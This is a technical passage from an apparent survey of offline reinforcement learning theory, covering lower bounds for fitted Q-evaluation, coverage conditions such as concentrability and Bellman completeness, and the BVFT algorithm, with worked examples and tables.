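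Wang, Foster and Kakade describe the amplification as a factor of √(d/2) at each of the H levels. The exact calculation has only H − 1 such factors, because the errors at the last level are independent, but each weight at that level uses only a tenth of the records. With N records per level, the final standard error is √2 · m^(H/2)/√N, which agrees with their count up to the factor √2. In general, the amplification per level is the sum of the coefficients in the special state's feature vector, so any mixture with a large enough sum will do, not only the equal one.

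### The exact error formula

The paper gives an equality for FQE's error on any problem with linear values. Let u_h be the error that noise would cause in the weights of level h if the labels used the true values of the next level. Let M_h be the matrix that turns an error in the weights of level h + 1 into an error in those of level h. It is the sample version of Σ⁻¹Σ_cr for that level. The error in the first level's weights is then

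u₁ + M₁u₂ + M₁M₂u₃ + … + M₁M₂⋯M_{H−1}u_H

and its product with the starting features is the error in the policy's value. (With a ridge penalty, each u_h also includes the bias from the penalty.)

The sum resembles the earlier series for the value error, except that M_h replaces γP^π and can enlarge errors. In the chain, only u_H is nonzero, because labels above the last level add no new noise. Every entry in the m × m block of M_h for the first action is 1/√m, so if all m weights have the same error, the block multiplies it by √m.

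To bound such products, Wang, Foster and Kakade compare two feature covariance matrices at each level. One describes the data at level h. The other describes the features one step after the data of level h − 1, with the target policy choosing the action. (At level 1, it describes the starting state and action.) The shift coefficient C_h is a number large enough that C_h times the first matrix is at least as large as the second in every direction. With a suitable ridge penalty, the squared error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

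C₁C₂⋯C_H · dH⁵ · √(d log(dH/δ)/N)

If the target policy always chooses the second action in the ten-level chain, C₁ is 10 and the other nine coefficients are 5, so their product is 10 × 5⁹, or about 19.5 million. Dividing this by N gives exactly the variance of FQE found above. The general bound falls more slowly with N, though according to the paper, conditions on higher moments would improve this. Even coefficients of only 1.5 at each of ten levels have a product of about 58.

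With H = 1, only u₁ remains and FQE is one ordinary regression on rewards. The bias is then 1/√5 = 0.45, and detecting it takes a few dozen records. The special state is still missing from the data, but with 10,000 records FQE predicts its value with a standard error of 0.03, the same as for the painkiller pill. With ten levels and 10,000 records at each, the standard error is 44.

Bootstrapping is essential to this growth. The paper notes that a polynomial number of samples would be enough to find a good policy if the regression labels were full returns from fresh rollouts of the policy under evaluation, but a fixed log cannot provide these returns.

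### Sparse rewards and data from one policy

The chain has noisy rewards and deterministic transitions, and its data come from hand-picked states. A second construction in the paper has noiseless rewards and random transitions, and all its data come from a single behavior policy. Rewards are zero until the last level, where one state gives a reward of +1 and another −1, much as in the diuretic records. From the ordinary states of the second-to-last level, the chance of reaching the +1 state is either one half or very slightly more.

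The log now includes the special states, but the behavior policy never takes the target policy's action there. The theorem gives a lower bound on the order of (d/2 − 1)^(H/2) samples, but its proof supports a stronger bound of (d/2 − 1)^(H−2). With d = 12 and H = 12, the first bound is about 16,000 samples and the second is again about 9.8 million.

This version assumes linear values only for the target policy. It also cannot make every policy hard to evaluate, because averaging the observed returns is enough to evaluate the behavior policy.

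### Adding a discount

With a discount, each label in the chain is γ times the prediction for the next special state. The error therefore grows by

γ√(d/2)

per level. The values stay linear if the reward in each special state is γ(√m − 1) times the value of the next one, and those values then grow by the same factor. For ten features, ten levels and a million records per level, the results are:

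| Discount γ | Factor per level | Factor over nine levels | Standard error at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 0.447 | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 1.57 | 56 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 541 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1,398 | 4.4 |

At γ = 0, the starting value is 0 in both versions, so there is no difference to detect. Errors grow along the chain only if γ²d/2 is greater than 1, which for ten features means a discount γ above 0.447.

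The condition dγ² > 1 in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, by Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, lacks the factor of 2 because their chain has only one action and so needs no features for a second.

Their chain also differs in that a discounted problem that never ends has a single weight vector for all states, so levels cannot reuse the same features as they do in the finite-horizon chain. With m states per level, d features are enough for d/m levels. The error grows by a factor of γ√m per level, and the number of samples needed grows by a factor of γ²m.

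At γ = 0.9 and m = 3, the number of samples grows by a factor of 2.43 per level. Thirty features make ten levels and a total factor of about 7,200, while sixty features make twenty levels and a factor of about 52 million. The bound is therefore exponential in the number of features. In the finite-horizon chain, the number of levels is the horizon, so the bound is exponential in the horizon instead. Growth is possible only when dγ² > 1, and a large bound requires dγ² to be well above 1.

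### Why the discounted bound can be infinite

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett also include a setting that raises the number of samples needed from exponential to infinite. Besides the chain, their problem has a second group of states. Each of these states gives no reward and leads to one ordinary state of the chain. Its features are γ times those of the state it leads to, so its records carry no information about the weights, as in the two-state example.

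The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is q/d, where q can be anything from γ² to 1. A share

(q − γ²)/(1 − γ²)

of the records comes from the chain and the rest from the uninformative states. At γ = 0.9, all the records come from the chain when q is 1, about 5% when q is 0.82, and none when q is 0.81. The number of samples needed is exponential in the first two cases and infinite in the third. Yet feature coverage is only 19% lower in the third case than in the first.

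Nothing similar can happen in a problem with H steps that meets the theorem's two assumptions. The last level has no next prediction, so fitting it is ordinary regression, and feature coverage ensures that its error shrinks as 1/√N. Each earlier level multiplies the error by a bounded amount. The combined factor may be enormous, but it is finite, so enough data will make the error small. If the ten-level chain had no noise, one observation of each of the 100 ordinary state-action pairs would determine every weight.

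A discounted problem has no last level to start from, and the same unknown weights appear on both sides of the Bellman equation. If the weights cancel, even noiseless data cannot determine them.

Stopping the two-state problem after H steps would make it finite while ignoring only distant rewards, which count for little, but it would break realizability. In the finite-horizon setting, realizability has to hold for every number of remaining steps. With one step left, s₀ has value 0 and s₁ has value r, but the class contains only functions of the form (γθ, θ), which cannot match those values unless r is zero. This partly answers the question Amortila and colleagues left open about whether the two lower bounds are essentially the same.

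### A bound for every data distribution

The chain is hard only because of where its data come from. If the data covered all 120 state-action pairs, a simple table of values would solve it. Zanette (2020) raised this objection in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* and showed that a better choice of data does not always make discounted problems easy.

In Zanette's setup, a helper chooses which state-action pairs to include in the dataset. The helper knows the whole class of possible problems, but not which one is real or what the target policy will be. For each chosen pair, the learner receives the exact expected reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many records of that pair.

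Each pair provides one equation for the unknown weights:

(φ − γφ⁺)ᵀθ = r

where φ⁺ is the average feature vector at the next step under the target policy. Suppose the helper chooses two pairs with features (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and cover the plane perfectly. If their discounted next features are (0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0), subtraction leaves (0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). Both equations now concern only the second weight, and the first could be anything.

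Feature vectors have length at most 1, so discounted next features have length at most γ and can cancel a component of φ only up to that size. Learning the weight in a hidden direction is therefore guaranteed only if the dataset includes a feature vector whose component in that direction is larger than γ. That vector must lie within about 26 degrees of the direction at γ = 0.9 and within about 8 degrees at γ = 0.99. The hidden direction depends on the target policy, so the helper has to cover every possible direction in advance.

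In many dimensions, that takes a huge number of vectors. For ten features, the formula in Zanette's theorem gives about 6,000 state-action pairs at γ = 0.9 and about 170 million at γ = 0.99. When values range from −1 to 1, no algorithm with fewer pairs can guarantee an error below 1 with probability above one half. The paper loosely summarizes the growth as (1/(1−γ))^d, though the exponent in the formula is closer to d/2. These are counts of distinct pairs, so repeated records of the same pairs don't help.

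One version of the theorem lets the helper gather data only by running policies and assumes that the target policy's value function is linear. A second version lets the helper pick any state-action pairs directly, and the bound holds even if every policy has a linear value function.

Zanette distinguishes the extrapolation problem in the finite-horizon chain, which more samples can reduce, from the bootstrapping problem in discounted tasks, which more samples cannot reduce. For example, classical experimental design for linear regression uses repeated measurements of at most d(d+1)/2 distinct feature vectors, or 55 for ten features. This works in a bandit, but in the discounted tasks it leaves most directions in feature space uncovered.

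### Offline and online learning

A learner that can choose new data after seeing earlier results may have a much easier task. Zanette proves this for finding a good policy, using an example with only three states but a continuous range of actions. One safe action has value 1/2. The others are vectors a in the unit ball with no negative entries, and their effects depend on a hidden unit vector w. Action a leads to a second state with probability min(aᵀw/γ, 1) and otherwise ends the process. In one version, actions with aᵀw greater than γ give a small reward, and the best policy has value 1. In the other version, they give no reward, and the safe action is best.

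An online learner tries γ times each of the d basis vectors in turn. The transition probability is then exactly the corresponding entry of w. After d trials the learner knows w, plays it as an action, and sees from the reward which version is real. For d = 10 this takes 11 policies. At γ = 0.99, an offline learner needs about 170,000 state-action pairs, even with the best dataset chosen in advance. An offline dataset also reveals w through its transitions, but by then it is too late to collect the one record that matters. (The count of 11 assumes that the learner observes transition probabilities exactly. Estimating them would take repeated trials.)

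Online learning can also require exponentially many samples. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show this for problems in which only the optimal policy's value function is linear and the number of actions is exponential in d. The number of samples needed is exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if the best action in every state is better than the others by a fixed margin.

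Zanette's result also depends on a form of poor coverage. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) points out that the concentrability coefficient in this setting would be larger than the number of states. The helper can choose any dataset within the sample budget, but none covers everything the target policy might do, so the bound does not apply to problems with low concentrability.

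## Hardness when the data covers every reachable state

In both the two-state problem and the chain, the target policy visits states where no logged transition starts, so concentrability is infinite. Their lower bounds may therefore show only that nobody can evaluate a policy in states missing from the data. They leave open whether the problem is still hard when the data covers every state that any policy can reach.

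Finite concentrability ensures that, with finitely many states, enough records eventually reveal the rewards and transitions of every reachable state, and a tabular method can then compute the values. But this may take several records per state, more than the uncompressed hospital data contains. Foster and colleagues therefore call an algorithm sample-efficient only if the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the effective horizon, the concentrability coefficient, the inverse of the tolerated error and log|F|, the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, with no separate dependence on the number of states. At γ = 0, least-squares regression on rewards meets this standard.

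In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang observed that every known guarantee based on concentrability also assumed something stronger than realizability, such as Bellman completeness. They conjectured that concentrability and realizability alone are not enough, but existing techniques seemed unable to prove it. Adding data to the earlier examples would not have given a proof, because their transitions are deterministic. With deterministic transitions, the squared temporal-difference error no longer contains the problematic term γ²Var(f(s′, π)), so minimizing it works whenever concentrability and realizability hold.

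Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021. For any limit S ≥ 9 on the number of states and any γ between 1/2 and 1, they construct a set of two-action problems and a class of two functions that contains the values of every policy. Concentrability is at most 16 for every policy. Yet any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) records loses a constant fraction of the largest possible value on at least one of the problems. The same bound applies to evaluating a single policy.

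### Reachable and unreachable states

The process begins in a start state with two actions. The first leads to a state W. The second leads to a random state from one part of a large set of intermediate states, and no policy can reach the rest of the set. From an intermediate state, the process moves to X, Y or Z regardless of the action. Once it reaches W, X, Y or Z, it stays there forever and receives a reward at every step, which is 1 in X and 0 in Y.

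Reachable intermediate states lead to X or Y, and unreachable ones lead to Z or Y. The problem has two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state at γ = 0.9 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
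| Value of the second action at the start | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The reward in Z compensates for the different probabilities, so all intermediate states in a version have the same value, reachable or not. The function f₁ therefore gives the correct values in version 1 whichever states are reachable, and f₂ does so in version 2. The first action at the start is worth 3.04 in both versions, while the second is worth more than that in one version and less in the other, so the better choice depends on the version. If the target policy takes the second action, any estimate of its value is wrong by at least 1.01 in one of them.

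Half of the records begin in an intermediate state drawn uniformly. One eighth begin in the start state and one eighth in each of W, X and Y. No record begins in Z, which no policy can reach.

### Evidence only from repeated states

The rewards in the log and the overall transition frequencies are the same in both versions. In version 1, half of the intermediate states are reachable, and a quarter of the transitions from those reachable states go to X. In version 2, a quarter are reachable, and half of the transitions from them go to X. In both versions, one eighth of the records from intermediate states end in X, three eighths in Z and half in Y.

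The two versions differ only in what happens after particular states. A record of the second action at the start ends in a reachable state, and any other record that begins in that state shows where a reachable state leads. But with a billion intermediate states, a log of 10,000 records has less than a 2% chance of containing any of them twice. Without repeats, the two versions produce practically the same data.

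A million records would contain about 31 such matches, enough to tell a chance of 1/4 from one of 1/2 more than nine times out of ten. The number of matches grows with the square of the number of records, so the data needed grow roughly with the square root of the number of states. The theorem guarantees only that they grow at least with the cube root, and its constant is small, so for a billion states the proof rules out success only for datasets of up to about 50 records. But the number of states can be arbitrarily large while the horizon, the concentrability and the two functions stay fixed, so no bound on the data needed can depend on those quantities alone. Foster and colleagues note that the construction works with a horizon of three steps, whereas the chain becomes hard only as its number of levels grows.

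### Over-coverage

Concentrability requires enough data from the states that policies can reach, but it does not limit how much data comes from unreachable states. Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for datasets that include unreachable states. The problem would be easy if the analyst could delete the records that start in those states, because the share of the remaining intermediate records that end in X would be either 1/4 or 1/2. But the analyst would need to know which states are unreachable. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes records of it standing on a shelf that it could never reach by itself.

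The bootstrapped term is what lets these extra records do harm. Suppose version 2 is true and an analyst tests f₁. In a reachable state the backup of f₁ is 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5, while f₁ predicts 2.25, so the Bellman error is −2.25. In an unreachable state the backup uses the prediction for Z, which f₁ wrongly puts at 3.33 instead of 10. That gives a backup of 1.5 and an error of +0.75. Over the intermediate states in the data, the average error is

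¼ × (−2.25) + ¾ × 0.75 = 0

The target policy visits only the reachable states, where the error is always −2.25. Discounted by one step, this error accounts for the whole difference between 2.03 and 4.05. A wrong prediction about a state the policy never visits hid the wrong prediction about the states it does visit.

The standard methods fail in different ways. The average squared temporal-difference error over the intermediate records is 8.4 for f₁ and 20.25 for f₂ in both versions, so minimizing it always selects f₁. When f₁ and f₂ are the two linear features, LSTD's matrix A is singular, and the equation requires only that the two weights sum to 1.

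The average squared Bellman error would distinguish f₁ from f₂, since in version 2 it is 1.69 for f₁ and zero for f₂. But without a richer function class, estimating it runs into the double-sampling problem: it requires two independent transitions from the same state and action, and a log without repeated states contains only one.

Bellman completeness fails badly here. The backup of f₁ in version 2 is 4.5 on reachable states and 1.5 on unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. With 100 intermediate states, 25 of them reachable, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sets.

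### Data from policies

A hospital's records cannot contain patients in unreachable conditions, so one could dismiss strong over-coverage as an artifact. Foster and colleagues answer with a second theorem, in which the data come from a mixture of distributions that policies actually produce. The number of samples must then be at least a constant times the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ))

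where C is the limit on concentrability.

The proof stacks many layers of the previous construction. States that were unreachable in that construction now lead into the next layer, and every state is reachable. Z comes after the last layer, and the chance of reaching it halves with each additional layer. The data can therefore satisfy concentrability while containing almost no records from Z. The data still mix two kinds of states in misleading proportions, which Foster and colleagues call weak over-coverage.

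Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, found this still somewhat unnatural. The data come only from the first two steps of the process, and the proof depends on leaving out everything that happens later. A log of complete hospital stays would include those later steps.

### The BVFT algorithm

Realizability can be enough if the coverage condition is stronger. Xie and Jiang (2020) showed this in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, with an algorithm called BVFT, short for batch value-function tournament. Jia and colleagues adapted it to policy evaluation. It compares candidate functions in pairs:

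1. For candidates f and f′, put two states in the same group if f gives them the same value and f′ does too, up to a small tolerance.
2. Treat the groups as the states of a small tabular problem, and estimate the Bellman error of f in each group from the average temporal-difference error of its records.
3. Repeat this for every opponent f′ and note the largest error that f receives.
4. Choose the candidate whose largest error is smallest.

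The true value function does well in every comparison, because a Bellman error of zero in each state also averages to zero in each group. A wrong candidate fails at least the comparison with the true function. In that comparison, both functions are constant within each group, so both are value tables for the small problem. If both had zero error in every group, they would both solve the small problem's Bellman equation, which has only one solution. The method averages errors before measuring their size, so it avoids the variance problem without needing two next states from the same state.

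The argument requires data in every group that matters in the small problem. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, f₁ and f₂ each give all intermediate states the same value, so these states form a single group. Both candidates have an average error of zero in that group. The data contains no records from Z, the only ones that could distinguish the two candidates.

Xie and Jiang exclude this case with a condition called push-forward concentrability, which requires

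P(s′ | s, a)/μ^D(s′) ≤ C

for every state, action and next state, with μ^D(s′) the share of records that start in s′. Any state that appears as the outcome of a record must then have enough records of its own. In version 1, some states lead to Z with probability 3/4, so a coefficient of 16 would require at least 4.7% of the records to start in Z. Almost any log of useful size would then reveal the reward there.

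The condition is demanding. If transitions are deterministic, each next state has probability 1 and must make up at least 1/C of the data, so the process can transition to at most C different states. Yet Foster and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that the condition cannot be relaxed by much.

### Coverage after grouping states

Jia and colleagues identify more precisely what BVFT needs. They follow the target policy through the small problem, where the chance of moving from one group to another is an average over the data:

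T̄(G′ | G) = Σ_{s∈G} μ^D(s, π) P(G′ | s, π) / Σ_{s∈G} μ^D(s, π)

The target policy is deterministic in this setting, and μ^D(s, π) is the fraction of records in the data that have state s and the policy's action. Aggregated concentrability is the largest ratio of how often the policy would visit a set of groups in this small process to how often that set appears in the data, ignoring sets the policy would rarely visit. This coefficient plays much the same role as feature-dynamics coverage does for LSTD.

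For problems with H steps, their version of BVFT estimates a policy's value within a tolerance e from about

C̄H⁶ log(|F|/δ)/e⁴

records, where C̄ is the largest aggregated concentrability over all pairs of candidates. A matching lower bound shows that, for any process and grouping, there are realizable problems with two candidate functions that need about C̄/e records, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds leave a gap in how the data grow with precision, but in both of them aggregated concentrability has replaced the ordinary kind.

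Aggregated concentrability never exceeds the push-forward coefficient. It can be smaller than ordinary concentrability, and equals 1 if the candidates put all states at each step into a single group. Jia and colleagues show that it can be exponentially larger than ordinary concentrability, even with only three states per step. In their example, the target policy's action moves the process from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, where it stays. The behavior policy takes this action with probability 1/H². Its usual action keeps the process in the first or second state with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it to the third.

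Suppose every candidate function assigns the same value to the first and second states. Under the target policy, the real process leaves this pair within two steps. But the pair's data comes mostly from the first state, because the behavior policy seldom moves from the first state to the second. The small process does not distinguish the two states and averages their transitions over the data, so it usually stays in the pair for another step. Meanwhile, the pair's share of the data halves at each step.

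With 20 steps, ordinary concentrability is about 14,000, while the ratio for the pair reaches 20 million by step 19. With 40 steps, the figures are about 119,000 and 70 trillion. To turn this into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues replace each state with a huge number of versions, so that the same version almost never appears twice in the log. All the data here come from a single behavior policy and cover every step, unlike the data in Foster and colleagues' second theorem.

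### Whole trajectories in the log

The data so far have all been separate transitions. Whole trajectories would make the reachable-state problem trivial, because an analyst could count how many of the processes that began with the second action ended up in X. A hundred such processes would usually be enough to distinguish 1/4 from 1/2. Foster and colleagues left open whether trajectories help in general.

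Jia and colleagues proved that they do not when only the target policy's values are in the class. Their three-state example does not show this directly, because the two actions and the states that follow would reveal which version is true. To prevent this, they repeat each step of the process K times. In all but the last repetition, the target policy's action leaves the state unchanged, while the other action replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The behavior policy chooses between them by coin toss.

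The target policy never takes the second action, so the policy's value stays the same. But nearly every logged trajectory contains at least one replacement between original steps. With K = 20, the chance that a trajectory has none is about 1 in 524,000. The steps after a replacement are unrelated to those before it, so a long trajectory is little more than a collection of separate transitions.

The resulting theorem shows that with two actions, two candidate functions and concentrability of order H³, any algorithm needs a number of trajectories exponential in H. This bound applies to estimates with error proportional to 1/H, so it does not rule out getting less accurate estimates from fewer trajectories.

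### When the values of every policy are linear

Trajectories do help under a stronger assumption about the values. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the value function of every policy that chooses actions from the current state alone is linear in d known features. If the behavior policy is also known and concentrability is at most C for all policies, their algorithm estimates the value of any such policy within a tolerance e from about

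C⁵H⁷d³/e²

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. A 2024 paper with an overlapping author list had already shown that trajectories suffice for finding a good policy. The new analysis lowers that requirement to C³H⁷d³/e², without knowledge of the behavior policy.

Unlike the lower bound of Jia and colleagues, this result requires every policy's values to be linear. In the lower bound, the target policy's values are linear, because any class of two functions fits inside a linear class with those functions as its two features, but other policies' values need not be. Tkachuk and colleagues also require coverage of all policies, but the three-state example satisfies that condition too. Trajectories are equally necessary, since separate transitions are not enough in the reachable-state problem even though every policy's values there are linear in f₁ and f₂.

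The algorithm uses trajectories to avoid bootstrapping where it would cause errors. Suppose that in some state "up" gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while "down" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so their values can be linear in a single feature that is the same for both. If the current prediction for the next state is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the bootstrapped labels are 1 for "up" and 0.7 for "down". No function of that feature can fit both labels, so the backup isn't linear in the feature even though the true values are.

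Tkachuk and colleagues build on a finding from online learning that this problem arises only in states where the choice of action makes little difference under any policy. Their algorithm skips such states. If Tuesday's treatment hardly matters, the label for Monday is the sum of the rewards observed on Monday and Tuesday plus the prediction for Wednesday. The clinicians may have chosen a different treatment on Tuesday than the target policy would, but by assumption this barely affects the outcome. Skipping every state in which the actions' values differ by at most α changes the policy's value by at most Hα. The new backups are linear, so the repeated regressions in FQE become reliable. Because the labels span several consecutive days, they cannot be computed from separate transitions.

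To choose which states to skip, the algorithm evaluates many skipping rules. It discards those for which the data leave too much uncertainty, then picks the one that appears to change the target policy's value least. It needs the behavior policy to compare these changes in value.

Although the bound is polynomial, it comes to 10¹⁵ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a problem with ten features, ten steps, C = 10 and a tolerance of 1 on values of up to 10. Tkachuk and colleagues also know of no computationally efficient way to run the algorithm. Che lists as unresolved a related case in which every policy's values are linear but the trajectories cover only one policy, and suspects that the same technique would work there.

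Choosing a policy can remain hard even when the class is Bellman complete and the candidate values are easy to narrow down. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves a lower bound for data that cover only the best policy. Two opening actions differ in immediate reward by a small amount Δ and lead to two large groups of states, to which every candidate function gives the same value. After one of the groups, earning that value requires an action that the log never shows. To tell which action is safe, the learner must either detect the difference of Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or see the same state twice, which takes on the order of √S. With trajectories, the requirement is the smallest of 1/Δ², √S and 2^H, up to a polynomial in H.

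The table below lists what is possible when the number of samples is polynomial in the relevant coefficients and does not depend on the number of states. Every row except the last is about evaluating one policy.

| Functions in the class | Coverage | Form of the data | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy | Concentrability, all policies | Transitions, any distribution | No (Foster and colleagues) |
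| Values of every policy | Concentrability, all policies | Transitions from a mixture of policies | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| Values of the target policy | Concentrability, target policy | Whole trajectories | No (Jia and colleagues) |
| Values of the target policy | Push-forward concentrability | Transitions | Yes (Xie and Jiang) |
| Values of the target policy | Aggregated concentrability | Transitions | Yes (Jia and colleagues) |
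| Linear values of every policy | Concentrability, all policies | Whole trajectories, known behavior policy | Yes (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
| Values of the target policy and all backups (completeness) | Concentrability, all policies | Transitions | Yes (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
| Values of the best policy and all backups (completeness) | Best policy only | Whole trajectories | No, for finding a good policy (Liu and colleagues) |

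## Conditions and methods that keep the error bounded

FQE diverged in the two-state example because the averages of its labels lay outside the function class. Bellman completeness rules this out by assumption.

### Why errors stop growing under completeness

In each round of FQE, the labels average to the backup of the previous prediction. If the class is complete, it contains that backup, so every round is an ordinary regression with a correct model. Let εₖ = fₖ − T^π fₖ₋₁ be the error that round k adds. Subtracting the Bellman equation for Q^π gives

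fₖ − Q^π = εₖ + γP^π(fₖ₋₁ − Q^π)

Each backup averages the error in the previous estimate through P^π and multiplies it by γ. If the function class isn't complete, the fit may have to replace the backup with the nearest function in the class, which can enlarge the error.

Jiang and Xie sketch the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the policy's value after K rounds is at most about

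(V_max/(1−γ)) · √(C log(|F|/δ)/n) + γ^K V_max

The second term comes from stopping after K rounds. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to 1% of V_max. In the first term, C is the largest ratio of the target policy's distribution at any single step to the data distribution. For "always go" in the stay-or-go log, C is 100, because the policy is always in s₁ from the second step on and only 1% of the records start there.

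The number of states does not appear in the bound, and the size of the function class has little effect. Going from a million candidate functions to a trillion raises the first term by about 35% at δ = 0.05. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 100, or by 10 if the term is measured as a fraction of the largest possible value.

Perdomo and colleagues show that completeness implies stability for linear classes. After the change of coordinates that turns Σ into the identity, k rounds can multiply an error by at most Lγ^k, where L is the length of the longest feature vector in those coordinates. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, L is 10 if the rarest pair makes up 1% of the data. Errors can therefore grow at first, but by no more than a factor of L.

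With a complete linear class, the data need to cover only the average feature vector under μ^π. Suppose the target policy visits the features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Their average is (1, 0), so records with the feature (1, 0) are enough to estimate the policy's value. Jiang and Xie caution that this does not guarantee accurate individual predictions. In this example, the records don't determine the second weight, so the prediction for either visited state could be badly wrong even when the average is right.

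### Testing completeness on the chain

The chain from *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* has linear values for every policy, yet it is not complete. Suppose the current prediction for the special state at one level is v. One level up, the first action in every ordinary state leads there without reward, so its backup is v and the first d/2 weights must all equal v. The linear prediction for the special state on that level is then

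√(d/2) · v

But the special state on that level also leads to the next special state, so its actual backup is v plus its own reward. The two expressions agree for only one v:

v = reward / (√(d/2) − 1)

which is the true value. For any other v, the backup lies outside the class.

With ten features, if a prediction is too high by 0.01, the actual backup is too high by the same amount, but the linear prediction is too high by 0.022. Under completeness, the error would move up the chain without growing.

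Adding a feature that marks the special state would make the class complete. However, no record starts in a special state, so there would be no data on the new feature and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ would fall to zero. The analyst could then not learn the rewards in the special states from any number of records, whereas under the original linear assumption the analyst could at least infer them from millions of coin flips.

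### Why more features can break completeness

Adding a function to the class helps completeness only if the class also contains that function's backup. Suppose a patient's daily reward is linear in excess fluid x, and under the target policy tomorrow's expected x is half of today's. The functions linear in x, with a constant term, then form a complete class.

An analyst now adds blood pressure y as a feature. If tomorrow's expected blood pressure depends on today's kidney function z, the backup of any function with weight on y includes z, so the larger class is no longer complete. Adding z restores completeness only if tomorrow's expected z is linear in the features already present. The true value does not depend on y or z, but FQE may put weight on y by chance, and the next round must then fit labels that the class cannot represent.

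Some structures do guarantee completeness. Jiang and Xie describe linear Markov decision processes, in which both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′)

for some unknown vectors ψ(s′). Averaging any function over s′ then gives a result that is linear in φ(s, a), so even the backup of a nonlinear function is linear. The price is a strong assumption about every transition in the process, including those that don't affect the value of the target policy.

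Another method starts with a list of candidate models of the transitions and rewards. The analyst repeatedly expands the function class by adding the backup of every function in it under every model, about once per step of the effective horizon. With 1,000 models and ten passes, the class grows by a factor of up to about 10³⁰, but the error bound depends on this factor only through its natural logarithm, which is about 69. If the true model is on the list, the resulting class is approximately complete. Searching it may take an impractical amount of computation.

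### Approximate completeness and partial coverage

Exact completeness is unlikely in practice, so it matters how quickly the guarantees degrade. Golowich and Moitra (2024) study this for the harder task of learning a good policy with linear functions in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The inherent Bellman error (ε_BE) is the largest distance between a backup and the closest function in the class, where the backup assumes the next action is the one with the highest predicted value.

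When the data cover the whole state space, the value lost is proportional to ε_BE. Golowich and Moitra assume instead that the data cover only some comparison policy. Their algorithm then finds a policy that falls short of the comparison policy by at most a coverage coefficient times a polynomial in d and H times

√ε_BE + 1/√n

No algorithm can improve on the square root of ε_BE, even with only two features, two steps and four actions. If ε_BE is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01.

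The proof starts from a simple case. At the second step, one action has features (1, 1 − ε_BE/2) and the other has (−1, 1 + ε_BE/2), or the two second entries are swapped. The data show that the second reward weight is 1, but not whether the first is +1 or −1. A policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 has average features (0, 1) and earns exactly 1. A policy that maximizes the known part of the reward picks the action with the slightly larger second entry. If the first reward weight and that action's first feature have opposite signs, the action earns only ε_BE/2, so a tiny error in the features loses nearly all the reward.

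Choosing actions at random solves this case, but the full construction adds states in which random choices cause large losses. As a compromise, the algorithm adds random noise of size about √ε_BE to the weights before picking an action. When ε_BE is zero, its loss shrinks as 1/√n, so completeness with partial coverage is enough for linear classes.

Completeness is not enough for general classes. Liu and colleagues proved this in February 2026 with the two groups of look-alike states described in the previous section, using a complete class of only four functions. Their proof is compatible with the result for linear classes because completeness is a stronger requirement there. A complete linear class must contain the backup of every linear combination of the features, while their theorem requires only that the class contain the backups of its four functions.

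In one analysis, the value lost comes from error in the estimated values and from difficulty in choosing a policy that is safe under all the values still possible. Completeness controls only the first source. A clear gap in value between the best action and the others controls the second, as does a penalty that keeps the learned policy near a reference policy. For the case with this penalty, the analysis reduces the number of samples needed for a tolerance e from order 1/e⁴ to order 1/e².

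None of this affects the evaluation of one fixed policy, where completeness and coverage of that policy are sufficient.

### Low distribution shift

An analyst who cannot defend completeness may be able to make an assumption about the data instead. Let Σ_next be the average of φ(s′, a′)φ(s′, a′)ᵀ over the log, with a′ drawn from the target policy. Distribution shift is low if

Σ_next ⪯ CΣ for some C < 1/γ²

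The symbol ⪯ means that, for every weight vector θ, the average squared prediction at the next step is at most C times the average squared prediction on the data.

FQE then converges because each round multiplies the root mean square error by at most γ√C, which is less than 1. If the current weights are wrong by θ, the labels are wrong by γφ(s′, a′)ᵀθ, whose root mean square is at most γ√C times that of the current error. Least squares projects these label errors onto the function class, which cannot increase their root mean square.

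The limit on C becomes very tight as the discount grows. In the diverging two-state example, C is 4/(4 − 3p), where p is the share of records from s₀:

| Discount γ | Limit on C | Condition holds if p is | FQE converges if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | anything | anything |
| 0.5 | 4 | below 100% | below 100% |
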